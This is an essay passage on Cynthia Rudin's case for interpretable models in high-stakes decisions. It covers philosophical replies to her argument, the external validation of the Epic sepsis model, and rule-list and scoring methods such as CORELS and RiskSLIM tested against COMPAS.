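Rudin also has a theoretical reason, based on noise, to expect accurate simple models. Mayo takes the reason to be a belief that nature is simple, but Rudin's paper explicitly declines to argue that way. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a keynote she gave in April, explains that outcomes such as re-arrest are partly a matter of chance, so two people with identical records may behave differently. Because no model can predict such outcomes perfectly, many different models are about equally good, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set. The argument gives less reason to expect a simple model where the input almost completely determines the answer, as with a clear photograph of a dog.

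### Where the argument applies

Rudin describes her paper as mainly relevant to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Because her notion of interpretability depends on the domain, it includes some neural networks for images. One network she helped develop identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the bird's head to a typical clay-colored sparrow's head, then do the same with the throat and feathers. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin considers this network interpretable because the comparisons are part of its actual computation rather than an explanation added afterward.

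But a person can't check this network the way they can check a points table. They can see which parts it matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity. A broad definition of interpretability makes it easier to find an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box. However, a judge or doctor then can't know from the word "interpretable" alone how much of the model they will be able to follow.

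Rudin does not want interpretable models everywhere. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary in three situations:

- the stakes are low, as in advertising;
- the model is completely reliable and the explanation would be trivial, for example that a mammogram shows no lesion;
- a person can check or correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart.

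They do not extend this exception to self-driving cars, however reliable, because people would need to know the cause of a crash. Few real models are completely reliable, so in practice most exceptions will be for low-stakes uses or for results that people can check.

In the August 2026 AIhub interview, Rudin said that black boxes are generally fine where people don't much care if things go wrong, such as in advertising or labelling pictures of dogs on Facebook. She also accepted them where a person can verify or correct the output, as with the outlines of organs in medical images. A doctor can easily check an outline because both the organ and the line around it are visible. A parole board can't check a prediction of re-arrest this way, because nobody will know for years whether it was right.

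In the 2023 Quanta Magazine interview, Rudin said that ChatGPT had changed her mind and that interpretability now seemed necessary even for low-stakes decisions, because language and image generators that nobody understands are harder to control and could spread misinformation. In 2026 she said that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model, and called this an important direction for future work.

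### The robot surgeon

People can also ask questions in a way that assumes the trade-off. In 2018 the organisers of the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge asked entrants to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes how one team broke the rules and sent in a fully interpretable model. Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote a 2019 article about the team's entry, in which they also discuss a thought experiment where a patient must choose between a human surgeon and a more accurate robot that cannot explain itself.

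Rudin and Radin call this a false choice because it leaves out a robot that is both accurate and interpretable. The two surgeons differ in two ways, since one is human and the other is a machine, and only the human can explain what they are doing. A patient who picks the robot shows that they prefer the safer operation, but not that the robot needs to be a black box.

This is a good objection to using the example as an argument for black boxes in general, but it is less help to a patient who needs surgery now if nobody has built the interpretable robot. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all the scientific evidence so far suggested such a robot could be as good as an opaque one. But their evidence came largely from image-recognition benchmarks, which test whether a model can name what is in a picture, a very different task from removing a tumour.

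In February 2020, the year after Rudin and Radin's article, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put his own numbers on a similar choice. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes his question: would you want to make a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate illegal if the human alternative had a cure rate of 80%? The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10%. If the AI surgeon had learned from data with too many white men in it, its failures might fall mostly on other patients.

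Mayo raises a different doubt, that the human surgeon may get the harder cases. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If 90% of the robot's patients are easy cases, its overall cure rate is 90%. If only 70% of the human's patients are easy cases, the human's rate is 80%. The two surgeons are equally good, and Hinton's ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in their patients. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox") likewise makes the choice depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. A well-designed clinical trial could account for differences between patients even if no one could interpret the robot's model.

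### Why black boxes persist

If interpretable models are so often as good, organisations need some other reason for using black boxes. Rudin gives four.

The first obstacle is profit. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers had a free rule they could apply themselves. Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from a model like the three-rule list that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. Of the four obstacles, she thinks only this one needs a change of policy.

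Interpretable models also take more work. Someone who knows the field has to help decide what counts as a readable model there, and finding the best one can be very hard computationally. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical points table by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before an algorithm helped him finish. Reading a model also tends to reveal problems in the data, which someone then has to fix. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

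The computing part of this obstacle has shrunk, though people who know the field are still needed. By 2021, methods that search for the best possible small decision tree could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables within about ten minutes, but the time could rise exponentially with the number of variables. Rudin said in her 2026 keynote that modern optimisation and computing had largely removed the barrier.

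A third reason is that universities teach researchers deep learning but rarely teach them to build interpretable models. Rudin also complained in 2019 that the standard software offered little help. People who believe in the trade-off may not try to build an interpretable model, so they never find out whether it would have worked.

Finally, Rudin argues that if a black box seems to find a hidden pattern strong enough to improve its predictions, an interpretable model might be able to use that pattern too. In her keynote, she described a widely used black box that could predict a woman's risk of breast cancer years ahead from her mammograms, but its predictions came without explanations. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a much simpler model around those differences, and it performed nearly as well.

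This supports her reply, since the readable model could use the pattern once people knew about it. But researchers first found the pattern by studying the black box, so the example is also a reason to build black boxes for discovery, even if a hospital later uses a simpler model.

### Two proposed rules

Rudin does not think a legal right to an explanation solves the problem. She argues that European data-protection law does not make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Her paper suggests two other rules.

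The stronger rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. To replace the lost profits, someone could pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. Rudin warns that if the rule applied too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could benefit society.

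The weaker rule would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers and regulators could then judge whether any gain in accuracy justified the loss of transparency.

Rudin puts the burden of searching for an interpretable model on the company, which has a financial reason to search badly and can't prove that no such model exists. Outside researchers have more reason to search well, and they can prove that an interpretable model exists by building one, but they need the data. They could build a three-rule alternative to COMPAS because records from Broward County, Florida, were public. Without similar access, they could rarely show that a company had violated the ban.

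A ban would also need to specify how much developers must search for an interpretable model. Hatherley quotes Rudin and Radin's suggestion that such a model may always be possible and that "we just have not been trying". If they are right, any black box could become illegal as soon as someone found an interpretable replacement, and hospitals and courts would need time to switch.

Rudin's ban would be simplest to apply to a model that is secret but not complex. If COMPAS is as simple as its documentation suggests, the company could make it interpretable by publishing it, with no change in accuracy. For such models, the ban would in effect require companies to disclose them.

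Under the reporting rule, the organisation that has the data searches for an interpretable model, but it would still benefit if the interpretable methods did badly. Rudin describes how machine-learning researchers put less effort into tuning rival methods than their own, which makes the differences look larger than they are. She expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful. But critics can only object if they can repeat the comparison, so the rule would work better if companies also had to share test data or let an independent laboratory run the test.

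Mayo points out that Rudin's proposal needs to specify how companies would show accuracy and reliability. Small tests can't establish whether two models are equally accurate. In the Bronx, only 18 manholes had a serious event, so finding one more would have raised the success rate by almost 6 percentage points, and a test of that size could not detect a difference of 1%.

The choice of test cases also affects how well a model appears to perform. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rudin and colleagues mention a model used in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Obvious cases can also make the difference between two models look smaller. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.70 on difficult cases and another has 0.60. If the number of negative cases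 is doubled by adding obvious ones that both models rank below every positive case, the AUCs rise to 0.85 and 0.80, and the gap halves.

A regulator would also have to decide how small a gap to ignore. If the rule required exactly equal scores, a black box that was ahead only in the third decimal place would be exempt from the ban. With a wider margin, the rule would sometimes force people to accept a less accurate model. Rudin's breast-cancer model, for example, performed nearly as well as the black box, so whether the ban applied would depend entirely on the margin.

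The reporting rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether two models perform equally well. A hospital would see both scores and could choose the simpler model or ask the vendor to justify the more complicated one.

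## Two replies to Rudin: approximate explanations and tested reliability

Rudin's proposed rules assume that an organisation gives something up when it uses a model nobody can follow. Several philosophers doubt this. Some argue that people can still learn from an opaque model, because an explanation can give understanding without being completely accurate. Others argue that a model with good enough test results needs no explanation.

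### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Rudin is concerned with explaining how a model works, but scientists usually care more about the phenomena they use models to study. A biologist who trains a network to recognise diabetic tissue, for example, does so to learn about diabetes.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can understand something about the world through a model whose workings they don't understand. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of why so many neighbourhoods are segregated, which can be run with coins on a checkerboard. Two types of coin represent two groups of residents. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put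 with only 30% of its neighbours of its own type.

Someone can run Schelling's model on a computer without knowing how the program stores the board or in what order the coins moved, and still learn the same thing about segregation. Sullivan concludes that hidden details don't by themselves prevent understanding. The main obstacle is what she calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. When Schelling introduced his model, nobody had shown that such preferences affect where people move. He had a *how-possibly* explanation, that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. A *how-actually* explanation, that they did produce it in real cities, needed evidence from outside the model, and studies in the early 1990s supplied a limited amount.

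Sullivan applies the same reasoning to neural networks. One of her cases is a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from patients' records more accurately than competing models do. She argues that doctors learn little about those illnesses from it mainly because they lack evidence connecting the patterns it finds to the causes of disease. The remedy is more medical research, which would be needed even if the network were simpler.

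The comparison with Schelling is strained, though. The hidden parts of his model are trivial, and everyone knows the 30% rule that produces its results, whereas in a neural network the rule itself is hidden. Researchers need some idea of what a mechanism might be before they can look for evidence that it operates in real patients, and an approximate explanation could give them one.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models, such as Schelling's checkerboard, which scientists use even though they know many of the details are false. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without representing what produces it, as a tide table does.

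### Oh's defence of approximate explanations

Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts this but denies that it makes such explanations useless to science. Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be entirely true *factivity*. Oh instead proposes *bounded factivity*, which allows an explanation to simplify if researchers state where it departs from the truth and keep testing its predictions.

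Oh's other principle, *mediated understanding*, is that researchers gain scientific knowledge from a model only indirectly. An explanation method identifies a pattern in the model's behaviour, and researchers use that pattern to form a hypothesis about the world, which they then test. Their knowledge of the field also helps them choose the explanation method and decide which patterns to investigate. Oh concedes that several popular explanation methods have failed tests of faithfulness, and relies on methods designed for particular tasks.

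The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on stained sections of human pancreas. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best-performing model relied instead on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue. Explanations of the model also led the team to look at the fat cells around the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. They measured the distance from islets to fat cells and, using a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index, found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. This result does not depend on how accurately the explanations described the model.

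Scientists can therefore tolerate an unfaithful explanation, but a loan applicant can't. Suppose a black box gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases, and a simple rule meant to explain it agrees with it in 90% of cases. The rule could be right in anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases, depending on whether the two disagree where the black box is right or where it is wrong. If the rule is always right, a scientist has made a discovery and has little reason to mind that it misdescribes the black box. But an applicant whom the black box wrongly rejected learns only that, according to the rule, the bank should have approved the loan, not why the bank turned them down.

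Oh argues that interpretable models are in much the same position as post-hoc explanations, because an interpretable model simplifies the world and an explanation simplifies a model. On this view, people who accept one imperfect simplification should be willing to accept the other. This is a fair point about science, but in a court or a bank the interpretable model produces the decision. It can be wrong about the world, as a black box can, but there is no separate explanation that could also be wrong about the model.

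Critics also worry that people read too much into explanations that confirm what they already believe. Oh replies that people do this with human experts too, and that anyone who took the worry to its extreme would have to rely only on explicit if-then rules. Oh treats this as a conclusion to avoid, but Rudin recommends something close to it for parole decisions.

Oh restricts the defence to models that researchers can access and that they use for science, and sets ethical questions aside. COMPAS fails both conditions because it is secret and courts don't use it to make discoveries. Many of Rudin's other high-stakes examples also fail both. Researchers who follow a misleading explanation will probably find out when their next experiment fails, but a parole board runs no experiment that would reveal its mistake, and the mistake harms the prisoner.

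Oh has a good answer to anyone who concludes from Rudin's paper that post-hoc analysis is worthless. Rudin's own team developed its breast-cancer model by studying a black box.

Sullivan argues that scientists can often learn from opaque models, but her later work supports a stricter standard for the high-stakes decisions that concern Rudin. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that a model needs more external validation and transparency when there is more *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a conclusion that turns out to be wrong.

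### A perfect explanation of a perfect predictor

In 2026 Oh narrowed the earlier defence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what scientists could conclude if both the model and its explanation were as good as possible. They write *f* for the real process, *h*\* for the model and *g*\* for the explanation:

*f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*

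Each arrow means "approximates". To check whether the model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with the outcomes of *f*. To check whether the explanation is faithful, they compare *g*\* with *h*\*. Neither check covers how *f* produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful, the world may not work the way the model does.

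In the New York manhole case, the engineers could see exactly how Rudin's model used neutral cables, but they needed their own knowledge of the grid to recognise that the cables were often a result of serious events.

Oh and Jin's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer interpretable models for scientific discovery. An interpretable model is in effect its own explanation, so *g*\* and *h*\* are the same, but *h*\* may still work differently from *f*. This difference between *h*\* and *f* matters less to someone who wants to contest a decision. Glenn Rodríguez, whose parole form contained a mistake, needed to know how COMPAS had scored him rather than why people reoffend.

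Oh and Jin still allow scientists to use explanations as a source of hypotheses. But researchers need some other support for these hypotheses, because even a faithful explanation doesn't show whether a pattern reflects a real cause or an accident of the training data. The diabetes study had that support, since the team measured the tissue itself, but the claim that nearby fat cells harm the islets is still a hypothesis.

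### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London thinks testing should settle the matter. His 2019 argument starts from medicine, where doctors often use treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote both examples from London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before they answer him. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows how. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risks of lower accuracy.

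Medicine also gives reasons to distrust a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many women had a more damaging operation than they needed because their surgeons believed a theory that nobody had properly tested.

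But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. Before a drug reaches patients, trials normally compare people who take it with people who don't. Developers can test a predictive model much more cheaply by checking its accuracy on old records, but that doesn't show that patients benefit. London agrees that models need demanding tests. He wants hospitals to compare a model with ordinary care in trials before using it, and then to use it only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, so his argument doesn't support using an untested black box. His charge of prejudice also applies only where the simpler model is less accurate, and Rudin says it often isn't.

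Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory for this position, which they call *computational reliabilism*. People are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors can trust a dose because dose-AI is usually right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The formal version is a comparison:

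P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the system is unreliable and has been right by luck)

Doctors need to be able to tell whether a system is reliable or has only been right by chance. Durán and Jongsma suggest checking its output against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether the results are an artefact of the model, reviewing its past successes and failures, and asking experts. A doctor can't work out from the inequality alone how reliable dose-AI must be before it is safe to give a patient the dose.

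Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. If a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, and Rudin makes a similar one, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which has no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma object to Rudin's alternative because building interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of having AI. That would be true only if interpretable algorithms performed much worse.

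They concede more to their opponents than their title suggests. They would add transparency to the signs of reliability, and even call it necessary, though not sufficient. They also argue that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could trust the prediction and believe they were putting safety first.

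### What tests can miss

Some sciences have excellent ways to check a black box. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes physicists who use one to replace a slow simulation. They can test it by comparing its answers with the original simulation's.

Astronomers make images of black holes by combining data from radio telescopes around the world, but the data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can still trust an opaque algorithm, provided other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to make it interpretable. Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, because scientists don't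 fully understand the simulations they use to model it. A network trained on those simulations could inherit their faults.

A parole board has much weaker ways to check predictions. It can't run a slower, more accurate simulation of a prisoner's next three years. It can compare old predictions with later arrests, but it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done if released.

Even plentiful data can mislead in this way. In an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. More records from the same hospitals would have made the model look right, because the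 asthmatic patients in them had received the same extra care.

London answers that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under ordinary care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different question. That is right, but somebody has to notice that the question has changed. A doctor who can see that the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma has a reason to ask why. A trial could also expose the problem, but patients might be harmed first.

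A model can also pass its tests in one place and fail in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works elsewhere, or for doctors and machines to make good decisions together. An aspirin tablet is the same at both hospitals, but a model's inputs depend partly on how each hospital treats its patients and keeps its records, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for aspirin.

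### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much outsiders can learn from testing and how long it can take. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic built the model into its patient-record software to warn doctors early. The first version was a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, essentially a weighted sum. Like COMPAS, it was opaque mainly because it was proprietary.

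Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). By then hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

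Patient Safety Solutions gives the rates behind this result. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. The approximate numbers per 1,000 stays are as follows.

| | **Sepsis** | **No sepsis** | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| **No alert** | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Doctors would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and the model would have missed two-thirds of the cases.

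This is good evidence for London's position. The researchers found a serious fault using only the model's scores and the patients' records. Reading the coefficients might have suggested what was wrong, but it wouldn't have shown that the model missed two cases in three, so an interpretable model needs the same kind of test.

Epic disputed the test's findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The researchers used criteria from two US government bodies, while Epic's definition, according to NHLBI, relied on treatment and care related to sepsis. Singh, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but that its definition was imprecise and relied on billing codes alone. More testing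 can't settle this disagreement, because people have to decide what a model should predict before they can measure its accuracy.

The Michigan result also doesn't carry over to other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital would need to run its own test, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them internally.

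Secrecy makes late testing more likely, because researchers without the formula need access to a hospital that already runs the model. If Epic had published the coefficients, researchers could have calculated scores from any hospital's old records that contained the right variables, before that hospital installed the model. Singh called for more open-source models for this reason. But secrecy probably doesn't account for the whole delay, since hospitals that already used the model had its scores and their patients' outcomes, and could have checked it themselves.

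Epic released a second, more complex version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own patients. In 2026 researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, though it still produced many false alarms and its performance varied between institutions. Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis, so comparing the two versions doesn't show whether the added complexity, the local training or the new definition helped.

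### What people want an explanation for

People affected by a reliable model can still have a complaint. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) accepts that their demands may be legitimate, but denies that "interpretability" is the right name for them. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan recommends looking for the best way to achieve that goal, which may not involve interpreting the model.

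This is often good advice when the concern is discrimination. ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants without knowing its formula. But someone contesting a single score, like Rodríguez, may need to read the model itself.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and co-authors object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail but may be mistaken about what influenced the decision, and nobody demands a description of the judge's brain. Zerilli and co-authors think algorithms should give the kind of reasons people give each other, in terms of beliefs and aims. A bank might tell an applicant that their income was too low for the size of the loan, without describing the calculations inside a neural network.

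This is a strong objection to a rule that requires companies to explain every parameter, but a weaker one to Rudin, who is comparing two kinds of model. If a readable model predicts just as well, judges' opacity is no reason to choose an unreadable one. Simple reasons also have to be true, because if income wasn't what led to the rejection, the applicant could earn more and be rejected again.

There are other reasons to require more transparency of algorithms than of judges. Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, so a flaw in it can affect far more cases than one judge's bad habits. A lawyer can also argue with a judge during a hearing, but not with COMPAS. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

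Hatherley and colleagues reverse London's charge of lethal prejudice. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially if the algorithm seems opaque to them. If doctors ignore an accurate black box but follow a slightly less accurate model that they understand, the less accurate model could save more patients. But this depends on how doctors behave, and those who are more willing to follow a model they understand may also follow it when it is wrong.

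How much the public values interpretability may depend on the setting. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discuss a policy question, in which participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. This makes sense because a patient and a doctor usually want the same outcome, so the patient can reasonably settle for whatever works. A prisoner and a parole board may want opposite outcomes, so the prisoner may have more reason to want an explanation.

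*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* describes a moral concern with decisions that have no explanation behind them. In the prisoner's case, a low error rate gives the board a reason to use the score. But a prisoner who hears only that the score is right 70% of the time has no way to argue that it is wrong about them, and doesn't know what they could do differently before the next hearing.

An interpretable model would give the prisoner part of what they need. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A person released at 22 can see from Rudin's arrest-risk table that their age added a point to their score. They could still reasonably ask whether the state should keep anyone in prison longer for being 22.

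## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin's argument depends most on the claim that interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones. Researchers test this by running both kinds of model on the same data. The result depends partly on how hard they searched for a good interpretable model, and for decades the usual methods for building one were fast but crude.

### The search for a short model

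A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. For both, Rudin writes the goal as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right)$$

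where $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of models, such as all rule lists, and *n* is the number of past cases. The first term is the share of those cases that the model gets wrong. Size is the number of rules in a list, or the number of end points (leaves) in a tree. The constant λ, like *C* in the general formula, is the price of one more rule. With λ = 0.01 and 7,000 past cases, an extra rule has to correct at least 70 of them.

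Suppose a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and a list of ten gets 31% wrong. The method adds λ per rule to each list's error rate and picks the list with the lower total. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.37 and 0.41, so it picks the short list. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.343 and 0.320, so it picks the long one. A designer who chooses a large λ therefore accepts losing some accuracy on past cases. Rudin claims that this loss is very small on many problems.

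Finding the best model is hard because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 9 billion lists of five rules. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, avoid searching them all by being greedy, which means they add whichever condition helps most at each step and never go back to check whether another combination would be better. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would do. If a greedy tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether trees are wrong for the problem or the method missed a good tree.

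Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solved this for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS. From the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected, it produced this model of who will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
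3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and discards most of them before they are complete. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of a new list already misclassify 36% of all cases, every list that begins with those rules will have a total of at least 0.38, so CORELS discards them all. It also drops any rule that decides less than 1% of cases, since such a rule could never reduce the error by as much as the 0.01 it adds to the total.

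CORELS takes a third shortcut when two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, and so leave the same cases undecided. It keeps only the more accurate list. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this step.

When the search ends, CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, which proves that none has a lower total. It usually finds the best list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and lists made from the conditions supplied. It still tells the designer to try another kind of model if the best list predicts badly.

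People can also spot oddities in a list this short. It predicts no arrest for a woman of 19 with three prior offences, who matches none of the first three rules, but predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with the same record, who matches the second. The list visibly treats young men differently from young women, whereas in the *Loomis* case neither side could prove how COMPAS used gender.

### Points and curves

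Scoring systems are much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one to predict who would violate parole, with points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have since devised hundreds, usually by hand.

An obvious way to get whole-number points is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, which gives each feature a decimal weight, and then round the weights. But rounding can lose information. If three features each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they would have added 1.2 to someone's score.

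RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the arrest-risk table, searches the whole numbers directly. With 20 features and 21 possible values for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. RiskSLIM approximates the error with flat surfaces, which are easy to minimise, and refines the approximation only at the whole-number solutions it finds. For a moderate number of features, this takes a few minutes.

Consider someone released at 23 with two prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance. The two arrests earn one point, the ordinance arrest another, and being under 25 a third. With a score of 3, the risk is

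$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1-3}} = \frac{1}{1+0.135} = 88.1\%$$

With the same record, a person aged 30 would have a score of 2 and a 73.1% risk of arrest, while a person aged 40 would have a score of 1 and a 50.0% risk. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by *e*, or about 2.7.

The table treats everyone from 25 to 39 alike. An additive model can be more precise. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

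score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(prior arrests) + *f*₃(…) + …

A person can plot each of the model's curves and read off, for example, how much a given age adds to the prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of recidivism, where risk should fall with age and then level off, a pattern that a curve can show but a straight line can't.

### Three rules against COMPAS

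Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS by tenfold cross-validation. They split the Broward records into ten parts. For each part, they built a rule list from the other nine and tested it on that part. The rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

The lists also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. COMPAS appears to be secret rather than complicated, so matching it shows only that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy. The random forest comparison matters more for Rudin's claim about complexity, because it shows that courts would have gained no accuracy from a far more complicated model either. Angelino and colleagues found the same when they used records of police stops in New York to predict whether officers would find a weapon.

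COMPAS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because CORELS built its lists from Broward County records, while the company had designed COMPAS for use across the country. A list made in Florida might be less accurate in Wisconsin, but a county with its own records could make its own list in minutes.

None of these models is very accurate. In *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026), small decision trees built from the COMPAS data were wrong about 33% of the time. When every method gets a third of cases wrong, equal accuracy is a reason to prefer the readable one, but the error rate may also be a reason to rely less on any of them.

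### The FICO credit challenge

The 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge was a harder test because strong teams competed on the same data. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model, which was against the rules. FICO, the main consumer credit-scoring company in the United States, supplied records of people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. The task was to predict from 23 features who would default. According to the Rudin team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), each feature was meaningful in itself and the two outcomes were about equally common.

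The team built a two-layer additive risk model that sorts the features into groups called subscales. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) describes its own version, in which a separate logistic regression turns each subscale into a risk between 0 and 1. A final logistic regression weights and adds up those risks to produce the overall risk, and anyone above 0.5 counts as a likely defaulter. An applicant can therefore see which part of their record raised their risk the most.

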